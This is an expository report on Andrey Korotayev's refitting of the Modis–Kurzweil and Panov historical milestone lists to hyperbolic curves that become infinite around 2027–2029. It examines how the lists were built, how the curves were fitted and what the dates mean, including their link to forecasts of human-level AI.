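# Korotayev's reanalysis of singularity dates from milestone lists and world population

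## Korotayev's claim and the terms needed to follow it

In 2018 the Russian historian and anthropologist Andrey Korotayev published a mathematical reanalysis of two lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and humanity. On both lists, the gaps between turning points shrink from billions of years for the earliest to a few decades for the latest. Korotayev fitted a simple curve to the rate at which the turning points occur. The curve becomes infinite in 2029 for one list and in 2027 for the other. He compared these dates with an equation for world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960. That equation has almost the same form as Korotayev's curve and becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, which he rounds to 2027.

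Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. "The Singularity" is also the name of a well-known forecast of extremely fast technological change around the middle of this century. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) took the dates as the sign of an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to a long deceleration. He saw no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude near these dates, even though they seem at first to support the forecast.

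### The people and the two lists

Korotayev works at HSE University and the Institute of Oriental Studies in Moscow. Before he turned to the milestone lists, he had spent more than a decade fitting equations of this kind to world population and the diversity of life. His 2018 article belongs to Big History, a field that treats the cosmic, biological and human past as one story starting with the Big Bang. Big Historians divide this story at "thresholds", of which the agricultural revolution is the seventh and the modern revolution the eighth. A dated singularity would be a candidate for the ninth, and Korotayev wrote partly to find out whether the calculations justified treating it as one.

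Theodore Modis, a physicist in Geneva, compiled one of the lists and published it in 2002 and 2003. It has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled the other at almost the same time, without knowing of Modis's work. His list has 20 entries, from the origin of life to 1991. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has held research posts at Google, made the idea of a technological Singularity famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

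Korotayev refitted two lists, Panov's and the "Modis–Kurzweil list", which Modis compiled and Kurzweil reprinted. Readers can easily think he refitted three, one each from Modis, Kurzweil and Panov, because Kurzweil's book contains two charts. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) first plots his own selection of events under the title "Countdown to Singularity". A few pages later he presents "Canonical Milestones", which he credits to Modis, who had merged the entries of many earlier lists into clusters. (Kurzweil counts 28 clusters, one more than Modis published.) Korotayev found the "Countdown" chart somewhat more convincing but could not trace its data, so he analysed the canonical milestones, for which Modis had printed every date. His summary nevertheless describes them as the events in Kurzweil's book.

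Kurzweil calls the entries in his list paradigm shifts, and Panov calls his phase transitions or biospheric revolutions. This report calls them all milestones, meaning events that a list's author counts as major turning points. Korotayev fitted the milestone rate, which is one divided by the number of years from a milestone to the next. For example, Modis puts the Industrial Revolution 225 years before 2000 and the next milestone, modern physics, 100 years before 2000. The gap is 125 years, so the milestone rate at the Industrial Revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. An infinite milestone rate would mean that no time passes between one milestone and the next.

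### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Kurzweil calls the acceleration in these charts exponential. Korotayev's central correction is that it is hyperbolic, which matters because only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity date.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, as money does at a fixed rate of interest. Logistic growth starts much the same way but has a ceiling. It is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then slows. Hyperbolic growth follows the formula C/(t* − t), where t is the current year, t* is the singularity date and C is a constant that sets the scale. The three can be hard to tell apart early on. In the invented example below, all three curves start at 1 and reach 2 after fifty years.

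| Year | Exponential (doubles every 50 years) | Hyperbolic, 100/(100 − t) | Logistic (ceiling of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | infinite | 3.0 |
| 200 | 16 | no meaningful value | 3.9 |

The hyperbola becomes infinite because its denominator reaches zero on a known date. Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before that date, so the first takes 50 years, the second 25, and the third 12.5. These times never add up to more than 100 years, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into a century. The exponential takes 50 years for every doubling, so an unlimited number would take unlimited time, and it stays finite at every date. It passes one million after roughly a thousand years, while the hyperbola does so about 53 minutes before the end of its hundredth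 year.

Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth differ in their feedback, meaning how the speed of increase depends on the quantity itself. This speed is proportional to the quantity in exponential growth and to its square in hyperbolic growth (dy/dt = y²/C, where y is the quantity). Korotayev explains that if the milestone rate grows hyperbolically, it rises four times as fast when it has doubled and a hundred times as fast when it has grown tenfold. Logistic growth begins with the same feedback as exponential growth, but the feedback weakens as the quantity nears its ceiling.

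After t*, the hyperbolic formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a count of milestones or people. Any real process that has followed a hyperbola must therefore stop following it before the singularity date. The formula does not determine how this happens. The process could level off like a logistic curve or keep growing along a steep but finite path.

### Double-logarithmic plots and R²

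The Modis–Kurzweil list covers ten billion years, which is too long for an ordinary graph to show recent milestones clearly. On an axis with one centimetre for every billion years, the 11,000 years since agriculture began would occupy about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis solves this problem by giving every tenfold increase the same length, so 10 to 100 years takes up as much space as one billion to ten billion. A double-logarithmic plot has logarithmic scales on both axes.

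These plots also help to identify a curve by eye. Write x for the time remaining, the number of years from a milestone to the singularity date. Korotayev's general formula for the milestone rate is y = C/x^β, where the exponent β allows for departures from a pure hyperbola. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log C − β log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −β. A pure hyperbola has β = 1, so its line falls by one tenfold step for each tenfold step to the right. An exponential looks different. It is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and it bends when both are.

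Kurzweil plotted his milestones on double-logarithmic axes and noted that they formed a reasonably straight line, yet still wrote of exponential growth. Korotayev is right to call this a mistake about the shape of the curve, because a straight line with that slope on such axes indicates a hyperbola. However, Kurzweil had measured time back from the present. Korotayev instead measured it back from an unknown singularity date and looked for the date that fit best.

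R² is the usual measure of how well a curve fits a set of points. It is calculated from two sums, the squared vertical distances of the points from the curve and the squared distances of the points from their own average. R² is one minus the first sum divided by the second. It is 1 for a curve that passes through every point and 0 for a curve that fits no better than the average. In Korotayev's analysis, the points are logarithms of milestone rates, and the hyperbolic fits have an R² of 0.9989 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.9991 for Panov's.

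For comparison, Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reported the best exponential fit to the Modis–Kurzweil list, with an R² of 0.2755. The exponential clearly fails in the recent past, giving a rate of about one milestone every 140,000 years throughout recorded history. It is hard to dispute that hyperbolic growth fits these data better than exponential growth.

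An R² of 0.999 is easier to achieve than it sounds, though, when the data span such a wide range. The slowest rate on the Modis–Kurzweil list is one milestone in 6 billion years and the fastest is one in 45 years, a ratio of about 130 million. Modis's dates leave 71 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, while the fitted curve gives a little over 100 million. That error barely lowers R² because it is small relative to the full range.

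### Two meanings of "singularity"

Korotayev's singularity is the date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite. In a question-and-answer text about his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil uses the word for a time when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human minds to follow, which he sets at 2045. He predicts that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

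AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies forecasts of AI, traces the 2045 date to the falling price of computing, not to the milestones. Kurzweil estimates the combined capacity of all human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second, and expects a thousand dollars to buy that much by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars is a billion times as much money, so spending that amount on computers each year would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

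Kurzweil does not expect anything to become infinite either. He writes that growth rates will "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and Kurzweil (2005), in *Epilogue*, repeats the point for computation, memory and intelligence. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, explains that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can hardly see. In the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he still expects the Singularity around 2045 and notes that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

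This somewhat weakens one of Korotayev's complaints. He finds it enigmatic that Kurzweil could explain mathematical singularities with the curve 1/x and miss the same shape in his own milestone chart a few pages earlier. Kurzweil did miss it, but his forecast never needed a curve that goes to infinity. Korotayev also remarks that 2029 is not far from 2045 and exactly matches a more recent date of Kurzweil's. He explains in a footnote to the 2025 version that this is the year in which Kurzweil expects humans to become immortal. Kurzweil has also long given 2029 as the year by which a machine will pass the Turing test, meaning it can pass for a human in conversation. The year appears in three separate calculations or forecasts, but they are about different things, so their agreement is weak evidence for any one of them.

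### Publication history

The analysis slightly predates the article, since slides by Korotayev (2017) already show the curve for Panov's list with its singularity in 2027. The full study appeared in English in the autumn 2018 issue of the *Journal of Big History*. It also appeared in Russian, as Korotayev (2018), in *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории*. Two years later it became the second chapter of a Springer volume on the subject, as Korotayev (2020), in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. Lecture slides by Korotayev (2022) repeat the conclusion about a slowdown. The 2025 republication, in the yearbook *History & Mathematics*, updates some references but leaves the dates and the conclusion unchanged from 2018.

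Korotayev has since used the same dates to forecast human-level AI. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability that AI will reach human level by 2027–2029 close to one, because these years coincide with the singularity dates of the milestone lists. The full text, in the Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences (2025), also cites forecasts by Kurzweil and by the heads of AI companies. They still reject the unprecedented technological acceleration that Kurzweil predicts, and still expect the pace of global evolution to fall over the long term once the dates have passed. The inference from the milestone dates to AI is weak. The lists end with the internet, the human genome and the collapse of the communist bloc, and the fitted curve doesn't identify what the next milestone will be, so the case for human-level AI by 2029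 has to rest on evidence about AI.

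## The two lists of milestones

Korotayev took his milestones from the lists of Modis and Panov almost unchanged, so his singularity dates depend on what those two physicists counted as a turning point and when they thought it happened. The table shows 18 of Modis's 27 milestones beside 15 of Panov's 20, including every milestone after 1400. Modis gives all his dates in years before 2000, but the table uses calendar years from the invention of writing onwards.

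| Modis–Kurzweil list | Date | Panov list | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion years ago | – | – |
| Origin of life, Solar System, oldest rocks | 4 billion years ago | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago |
| First eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus), oxygen in the atmosphere | 2 billion years ago | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion (rapid spread of animal forms), land plants, first reptiles | 430 million years ago | Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million years ago |
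| First flowering plants | 139 million years ago | – | – |
| First primates, asteroid collision, end of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million years ago | End of the dinosaurs, rise of mammals | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools, *Homo erectus* | 2.2 million years ago | First stone tools, *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.6 million years ago |
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 years ago | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000–600,000 years ago |
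| Rock art | 35,800 years ago | Advanced hunting tools, art | 40,000 years ago |
| Agriculture | 11,000 years ago | Agriculture | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Wheel, writing, large civilisations | 2907 BC | First states, writing | 4000–3000 BC |
| Democracy, city states, Buddha | 437 BC | Iron Age empires, Socrates, Buddha | 800–500 BC |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | AD 560 | Start of the Middle Ages | AD 400–630 |
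| Renaissance, printing, discovery of the New World | 1461 | Start of the modern period, printing, manufacture | 1450–1550 |
| Industrial Revolution, French and American revolutions | 1775 | – | – |
| – | – | Second industrial revolution, telegraph | 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, radio, electricity, car, aeroplane | 1900 | – | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | Information revolution | 1950 |
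| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Collapse of the communist bloc, information globalisation | 1991 |

After 1400, the lists differ mainly over industry. Modis puts the Industrial Revolution in the 1770s and adds a milestone for the science and machines of 1900. Panov has a single industrial milestone between the Renaissance and 1950, in the 1830s, when mechanised industry and the telegraph appeared.

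### How Modis built his list

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the selection could be biased, so he looked for lists compiled by other people. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists containing 302 dates. One was Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Others came from the American Museum of Natural History, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer.

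Only Boyer and Modis had set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The other authors mostly wanted to put events into perspective, and Modis took an event's presence on their lists as a sign of its significance. This is a loose test. Sagan's calendar, for instance, has ten entries between 5,000 and 500 years ago, roughly 500 years apart. One second of the calendar represents about 475 years, and Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be finding an event for each second.

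The thirteenth list is Modis's own. He included it partly because the other twelve neglected the twentieth century. Only Sagan's covered it, with one entry for the whole modern period. The milestones of 1950 and 1995 therefore come from Modis alone. By using outside lists, he answered the charge of bias for most of the past, but not for the latest entries, which have the most influence on the fitted date.

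To merge the 302 dates, Modis drew a histogram, a chart that counts how many dates fall into each time interval. He used longer intervals for earlier times, choosing the lengths so that each interval would contain one cluster of dates. Each cluster then became one "canonical" milestone. Modis (2024) explains in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that the dates generally represent averages of clustered events, so some events look misdated. The asteroid collision is dated to 54.6 million years ago because its cluster also includes early primates, although the museum and the Britannica put the end of the dinosaurs at 65 and 66 million. The Cambrian explosion, which shares a cluster with the first trees and reptiles, is dated to 430 million years ago, whereas Modis himself had contributed a date of 530 million.

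The lengthening intervals raise a more serious problem. If every milestone were exactly twice as old as the next, at 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, each gap would be half the age of the milestone that opens it. The milestone rate would then always be two divided by that age, which is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the present. Intervals that lengthen in proportion to age tend to produce this kind of spacing, even if the events are spread less regularly. On Modis's list, every milestone is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as its successor, except for the last pair, at 50 and 5 years before 2000.

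Modis denies that his intervals were arbitrary and says they became obvious after he had plotted the dates on several ordinary scales. His sources do list far more events per century for recent times than for the distant past, so the acceleration is in the sources, but the clustering may have made it look more regular than it is.

Modis also assumed that all his milestones are equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one:

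importance = complexity added × duration.

If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap before the next. Korotayev's milestone rate is this added complexity with importance set to one. The next milestone came 50 years after modern physics and 6 billion years after the formation of the Milky Way, so by this definition modern physics added 120 million times as much complexity as the formation of the galaxy.

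Modis defends treating the milestones as equally important by arguing that those of the highest importance are by definition comparable. This doesn't follow, because in the same passage he invokes the 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the milestones would account for four fifths of the complexity. Quantities that obey this rule are usually very unequal near the top as well, just as the fortunes of the very rich differ more than those of people on ordinary incomes. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) concedes that equal importance is a simplification, but considers it defensible because each milestone reshaped later human development. Korotayev can do without Modis's definition of complexity but still needs the equal weighting, since his milestone rate counts the origin of life and the internet as one milestone each.

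### What Panov counted as a revolution

Panov calls his milestones biospheric revolutions, treating human society as part of the biosphere. In most of them, a new form of life or society takes the leading role from an older one. In the oxygen crisis, cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which killed off many of the microbes that lived without it. Oxygen-breathing organisms with more complex cells replaced them. Reptiles took the lead on land after most of the old amphibians died out, and mammals took it after the dinosaurs. Later, farming replaced foraging, and feudal economies followed the western Roman Empire.

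Panov's idea is narrower than Modis's, which explains some of the gaps in Panov's columns. The Milky Way is missing because it formed before there was a biosphere. Flowering plants are missing because they changed the vegetation, while Panov looks mainly at which animals were dominant.

But Panov did not apply the idea evenly. One entry, at 400,000 years ago, marks the appearance of standardised, symmetrical stone tools, and the last combines a political collapse with the spread of information networks. Neither is comparable to the oxygen crisis by any obvious measure. Panov also had to judge when enough had changed to count as a revolution. He counted none in the roughly 2.5 billion years between the origin of life and the oxygen crisis, saying that the biosphere went through no great shocks in its first 2 to 2.5 billion years.

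### How independent the two lists are

Korotayev's argument relies heavily on the claim that Modis and Panov worked independently. Panov presented his list at an astronomy seminar in Moscow in November 2003, and he did not read Modis's 2002 paper until March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him.

Korotayev also compared Modis's and Panov's references and found no source in common. Modis took twelve lists from eleven outside sources, all written in English by Western scientists. Of the 30 works Panov cited, 18 were by Russian scientists, nine were Russian translations of Western works, and three were Western works in English.

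The contents differ too. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Both lists include a milestone dated 1950, but the descriptions differ. Korotayev emphasizes the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, for which Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. He calls the correlation there "really weak".

Panov's and Modis's lists have several events in common. Both include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the use of fire, and both have milestones for the early apes and the first members of the human line. Their dates are weaker evidence of similarity. Each of Panov's seven milestones has one of Modis's within 30 per cent of its date, but Modis's milestones are so close together on a logarithmic scale that most dates would fall near one of them.

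Two authors can use different books and still get the same facts. Russian and Western geologists share one geological time scale, and historians in both traditions divide the past into much the same periods. Panov's Western sources also contain ideas that influenced Modis's sources. These sources include the 1980 paper in which Luis Alvarez and colleagues blamed an asteroid for the mass extinction, and a book by Karl Jaspers, the German philosopher who named the Axial Age, the period of Socrates and the Buddha. Modis's list has milestones for both the extinction and the Axial Age. The two lists are independent selections from a common chronology, so their agreement cannot show that the chronology divides naturally at these points.

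Modis and Panov also compiled their lists at about the same time, within a few years of 2000. People tend to distinguish more events in the recent past than in remote periods, partly because more evidence survives and partly because recent changes still affect them. Because of this tendency, the milestones in both lists will get closer together towards 2000, so the agreement between the lists does not rule it out as the explanation for the acceleration.

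The lists agree especially well on recent milestones. Each has one in 1950 and another in the 1990s, so the final gap is 45 years for Modis and 41 for Panov. These entries affect the fitted date most. The differences that Korotayev emphasises are in the distant past, where moving a milestone by a million years hardly changes the fitted date.

### Data choices before the fit

Korotayev made several decisions about the data before fitting a curve. The largest was to set aside Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, whose data he could not trace. He sometimes attributes the 2029 date to that chart, but his analysis does not show whether the chart's data would give that year.

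Korotayev also left out the Big Bang. Modis's full list starts with it, about 15.5 billion years ago, which accounts for the 28 clusters that Kurzweil mentions. Korotayev followed Kurzweil in starting with the Milky Way and called this reasonable. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2024) gives a better reason by treating early cosmic development as a separate pattern that slowed down over time. The omission does little harm, because it removes a gap of 5.5 billion years next to one of 6 billion, and Modis reports that dropping even the first two milestones would barely change his fitted curves.

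Panov published his list in Russian and in English in 2005, with slightly different dates. Korotayev preferred the Russian version to keep the sources independent, because Panov had added references for the English version, including four articles in the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had also used. The Russian version often gives a range of dates, and Korotayev replaced each range with its midpoint. For example, the start of the Middle Ages became AD 515 and the start of the modern period became 1500.

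The choice of version hardly matters after 1400, since the midpoint for the second industrial revolution is 1835 and the English date is 1830. The midpoints Korotayev uses put 985 years between the start of the Middle Ages and the start of the modern period, but Panov's ranges allow anything from 820 to 1,150.

In a popular article of 2003, Modis dated the invention of agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000 years ago. Korotayev regarded this as a misprint and swapped the two dates. It was probably not a misprint, because Modis also dated agriculture to 19,000 years ago in Sagan's list and repeated both of the 2003 dates in 2024. Korotayev's date for agriculture is much closer to the archaeological evidence, but the swap does not affect the fit because both dates remain on the list.

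Korotayev eventually decided to count Modis's dates back from 2000, as Modis specifies. This works well for the four latest milestones. Three earlier figures, 4,907, 2,437 and 539 years ago, puzzled Korotayev, who suspected that Modis had calculated them a few years before 2000 and never updated them. A simpler explanation is that they are averages, since the mean of several dates is rarely a round number. An error of a few years would make little difference to gaps of several centuries.

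*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reuses both lists but reads Modis's figures as years before 2020 instead of 2000. This moves the internet from 1995 to 2015, and DNA and the transistor from 1950 to 1970. The paper converts Panov's calendar dates correctly, so the two lists no longer align. A 20-year error is negligible for the dinosaurs but large in a calculation whose result lies only a few decades after the last milestone.

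### Korotayev's doubts about the milestones

Korotayev writes that he had "serious doubts" when he first came across the calculations of Modis and Panov, and that he is not surprised when other historians react the same way. He began to take the lists seriously only after he fitted curves to them himself and found that the two curves were almost the same. He still has "lots of complaints" about how Modis and Panov selected, described and dated their milestones.

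Korotayev's doubts deserve more weight than he finally gave them. A close fit is evidence that the dates follow a regular pattern, but the way people select and group events can also produce one, so the fit is not evidence that Modis and Panov picked the right events.

Modis has since revised his choices. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, uses only 14 milestones, all from human history, beginning with fire and ending with AI. In his 2026 article, he says Nobel laureates and other reputable sources corroborated the selection, which he regards as inherently subjective. He moved the domestication of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* from 555,000 to 300,000 years ago, so fire now comes first. He also moved the Renaissance from 1461 to 1513 and the Industrial Revolution from 1775 to 1800, kept the internet at 1995, and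 added AI at 2023.

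## How the lists were turned into singularity dates

Korotayev calculated a singularity date from the milestones' dates alone. He converted the gaps between milestones into rates, then looked for the year that made those rates fit a simple curve most closely. Readers can check the arithmetic for the latest milestones by hand.

### From gaps to rates

Kurzweil's charts plot the "time to next event" on the vertical axis, so they slope downwards towards the present. Korotayev divided one year by this time to get the milestone rate. Panov had already done the same in a chart for his 2003 seminar and called the result the frequency of phase transitions per year. Korotayev finds it amazing that Kurzweil did not take this step in his 2005 book, because Kurzweil had written about a "paradigm shift rate" in 2001.

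Converting the gaps to rates matters less than Korotayev suggests. On a logarithmic axis, a number and its reciprocal lie equally far from 1 on opposite sides, so the conversion only turns the chart upside down. A curve fitted to the logarithms of the gaps has the same R² and singularity date as one fitted to the logarithms of the rates. The conversion does make the chart easier to read, since most people will recognise a hyperbola more readily in a rate that rises steeply than in a gap that shrinks to zero.

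Each rate belongs to the milestone at the start of its gap. The last milestone on a list has no rate because nothing follows it, so Modis's 27 milestones give 26 rates and Panov's 20 give 19. The internet and the collapse of the communist bloc are used only to mark the end of the gap that began in 1950.

### The search for the best date

Korotayev's formula for the milestone rate is y = C/x^β, where x is the time remaining. Nobody can measure x without knowing the singularity date, so he found the date by trial:

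1. Choose a trial date and count the years from each milestone to it.
2. Plot the milestone rates against these times remaining on double-logarithmic axes.
3. Draw the straight line that fits best by the method of least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. The slope of the line gives β and its height gives C.
4. Repeat with other trial dates and keep the date whose line fits best.

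In 2018 Korotayev described this as a search for the best hyperbola. The 2025 version calls the curve a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to a constant power of another. This term is more accurate because he estimated the exponent from the fit instead of assuming its value.

Because Korotayev fitted the logarithms of the gaps, an error of 20 per cent counts equally whether the gap is 6 billion years or 45 years. If he had fitted the gaps in plain years, the few oldest would have determined almost all of the fit. Bellina and colleagues did use plain years, with a straight line forced through the last milestone with a known rate, and they obtained different dates from the same lists.

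Changing the trial date noticeably moves only the recent points. Moving it from 2000 to 2100 triples the time remaining after the 1950 milestone, from 50 to 150 years, but adds less than 1 per cent to the time remaining after the invention of agriculture. The singularity date therefore depends on the last few milestones, while the older ones determine the slope of the line.

On the Modis–Kurzweil list, the actual rate at the 1950 milestone is 0.022 a year. The best curve for a trial date of 2000 rises too steeply at the end and gives 0.036, while the best curve for 2100 is too flat and gives 0.016. The best date, 2029, gives 0.026, which is still too high, but a later date would worsen the fit at the 1900 milestone, where the curve is already too low. The table compares the last seven rates with the curve for 2029, using the simplified form 2.054/x.

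| Milestone | Next milestone | Gap in years | Milestone rate | Years to 2029 | Rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2907 BC | 437 BC | 2,470 | 0.00040 | 4,936 | 0.00042 |
| 437 BC | AD 560 | 997 | 0.0010 | 2,466 | 0.00083 |
| AD 560 | 1461 | 901 | 0.0011 | 1,469 | 0.0014 |
| 1461 | 1775 | 314 | 0.0032 | 568 | 0.0036 |
| 1775 | 1900 | 125 | 0.0080 | 254 | 0.0081 |
| 1900 | 1950 | 50 | 0.020 | 129 | 0.016 |
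| 1950 | 1995 | 45 | 0.022 | 79 | 0.026 |

The Industrial Revolution lies almost exactly on the curve, but the neighbouring milestones fit less well. The curve implies a gap of 63 years after the 1900 milestone and 38 years after the 1950 one, whereas Modis's list has gaps of 50 and 45 years. Over the whole list, the actual gaps range from about 0.7 to 1.5 times the length the curve implies. The largest discrepancy is between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, which are 1.6 million years apart in Modis's list but 1.1 million according to the curve.

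### The two equations and the exponent

For the Modis–Kurzweil list, the best fit is

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989.

For Panov's list, it is

y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991.

Panov's own calculation, by a different method, had given 2004. Both R² values are very high partly because the time remaining is mostly the sum of the gaps still to come, so the two quantities in the fit are related by construction.

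Korotayev had expected the equations to look alike, but not "SO SIMILAR" (his capitals). The exponents impressed him more than the closeness of the dates. The fitting procedure does not fix the exponent at 1, yet both lists give a value within about 1 per cent of it.

An exponent of exactly 1 has a simple meaning. The gap is one divided by the rate, so y = C/x becomes

gap = x/C.

Every gap then takes up the same share of the time remaining. With C = 2.054, the share is about 49 per cent, whether 10 billion years remain or 79 years. With any other exponent, the share would depend on how much time remains. If the exponent were 1.1, the share at the formation of the Milky Way would be more than six times the share in 1950. With the fitted exponent of 1.003, the two shares differ by only 6 per cent.

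Because the exponent is near 1, Korotayev can describe stars, animals and machines with one rule. He makes the same point with charts of the last 2 billion years, the last 400,000 and the last 12,000, all with the same curve and constants. He concludes that evolution on Earth has followed "sufficiently rigorous global macroevolutionary regularities". With an exponent near 1, he can also use a simpler equation, C/(t* − t), which has the same form as the one for world population.

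Korotayev is right to find the exponent more impressive than the dates, because the lists determine it much more precisely. On the Modis–Kurzweil list, every trial date from 2000 to 2100 gives an exponent between 0.99 and 1.02, so the exponent doesn't support 2029 over any other date in that range.

The exponent has another possible explanation. For an old milestone, the time remaining until the singularity is nearly equal to the milestone's age, so an exponent of 1 means that gaps are a constant share of age. Modis's lengthening intervals tend to create this pattern, and so may people's tendency to distinguish more events in the recent past. Under the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing, so the smallest gap they notice between past events would grow in proportion to the events' age.

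In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series but still attributes the pattern in both lists mainly to a real acceleration. The exponent cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both lead to a value of 1, but the singularity date could. If perception explained the whole pattern, the curve should become infinite around 2000, when Modis and Panov were looking back, but the best fits put that point 27 to 29 years later. Korotayev's case for a real acceleration therefore depends on the lists being precise enough to distinguish 2000 from 2029.

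### What the curve means

Korotayev puts the equation into words by rounding the numerator to 2. Two hundred years before the singularity date, in 1829, the rate is 2/200, or one milestone a century. Two thousand years before it, in AD 29, the rate is one a millennium. The rate is one every 100,000 years at 200,000 years before the date, and one every billion years at 2 billion years before it. Whenever the time remaining falls to a tenth, the rate grows tenfold. Korotayev says this kind of acceleration makes "perfect sense" to him.

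The same curve can be written as a rule for how fast the rate changes. Start from

y = C/(t* − t).

Differentiating with respect to time gives

dy/dt = C/(t* − t)².

Since C/(t* − t) is y, the right-hand side equals y² divided by C, so

dy/dt = y²/C.

With the fitted numerators this is about 0.49y² for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.53y² for Panov's. Korotayev rounds both to 0.5y².

Dividing by y shows the growth in percentage terms:

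(1/y) dy/dt = y/C = 1/(t* − t).

The milestone rate was growing by about 0.05 per cent a year in AD 29 and by 0.5 per cent a year in 1829. If the growth were exponential, this percentage would stay constant.

### The comparison with an exponential

The exponential that Korotayev fitted to the same 26 rates, with an R² of only 0.28, is

y = 0.000007 × e^(−0.000000001x),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

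The exponential fits poorly because 22 of the 26 rates fall in the last 430 million years, about 4 per cent of the time the list covers. The milestone rate grew nearly five-million-fold in that period, while the fitted exponential less than doubled. An exponential steep enough to fit recent centuries would give rates far too low for earlier times. If the rate had always doubled every fifty years, it would have been far below one milestone in the age of the universe when agriculture began.

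In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defines exponential growth in the usual way and describes evolution as exponential from its beginning, so this failure refutes some of what he wrote.

Kurzweil wrote that the pace of technology grows "(at least) exponentially", which also describes a hyperbola. He often preferred a "double" exponential, in which the percentage growth rate itself increases exponentially. His main evidence came from computers, whose speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

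Kurzweil also gives a simple model of this growth. He assumes that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Computing power then grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth becomes double exponential. Neither version has a singularity date, because computing power stays finite at every date. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers, for example, gives roughly 10⁵⁸ calculations per second for a thousand dollars in 2100.

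Korotayev did not test a double exponential on the milestones, but it would also fail, at least over the whole list. In a double exponential, the percentage growth rate is multiplied by the same factor in equal periods of time. On Korotayev's curve, this rate takes 1.8 billion years to grow tenfold between 2 billion and 200 million years before the singularity date, but only 1,800 years to grow tenfold between AD 29 and 1829.

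For the years around 2001, though, the milestones can hardly distinguish between the descriptions. Kurzweil estimated then that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling about every decade, and that the acceleration was itself speeding up. On the hyperbola that ends in 2029, the next doubling after 2001 takes 14 years. The curves diverge later, as the hyperbola's doubling times shrink to 7 years, then 3.5, and so on.

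### Exponential by milestone, hyperbolic by year

Much of the disagreement over the word "exponential" comes from measuring growth sometimes against the number of milestones and sometimes against time. If each milestone doubles the rate at which milestones occur, that rate grows exponentially with the number of milestones. Because the intervals between milestones also shrink, the rate grows much faster than exponentially over time.

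Modis fitted his curves against each milestone's number on the list instead of its date, because recent milestones are so close together that he thought neither an exponential nor a logistic curve could describe them as a function of time. In his exponential fit, each milestone's complexity, which is equivalent to Korotayev's milestone rate, is 2.1 times that of the previous milestone.

That fit puts the next five milestones at 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The gaps shrink from 6.5 years to 3.1, 1.5 and 0.7. If the series continues forever, the remaining gaps add up to less than a year, and the dates never get past 2021. Modis's exponential therefore has a singularity date too, although he doesn't describe it in those terms.

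The general proof takes two lines. Let n be the number of milestones so far, so that the milestone rate y is dn/dt, the speed at which n increases. If the rate grows exponentially with n, then y = y₀e^(bn), where y₀ and b are constants. Differentiating with respect to time gives

dy/dt = b × y × dn/dt = by².

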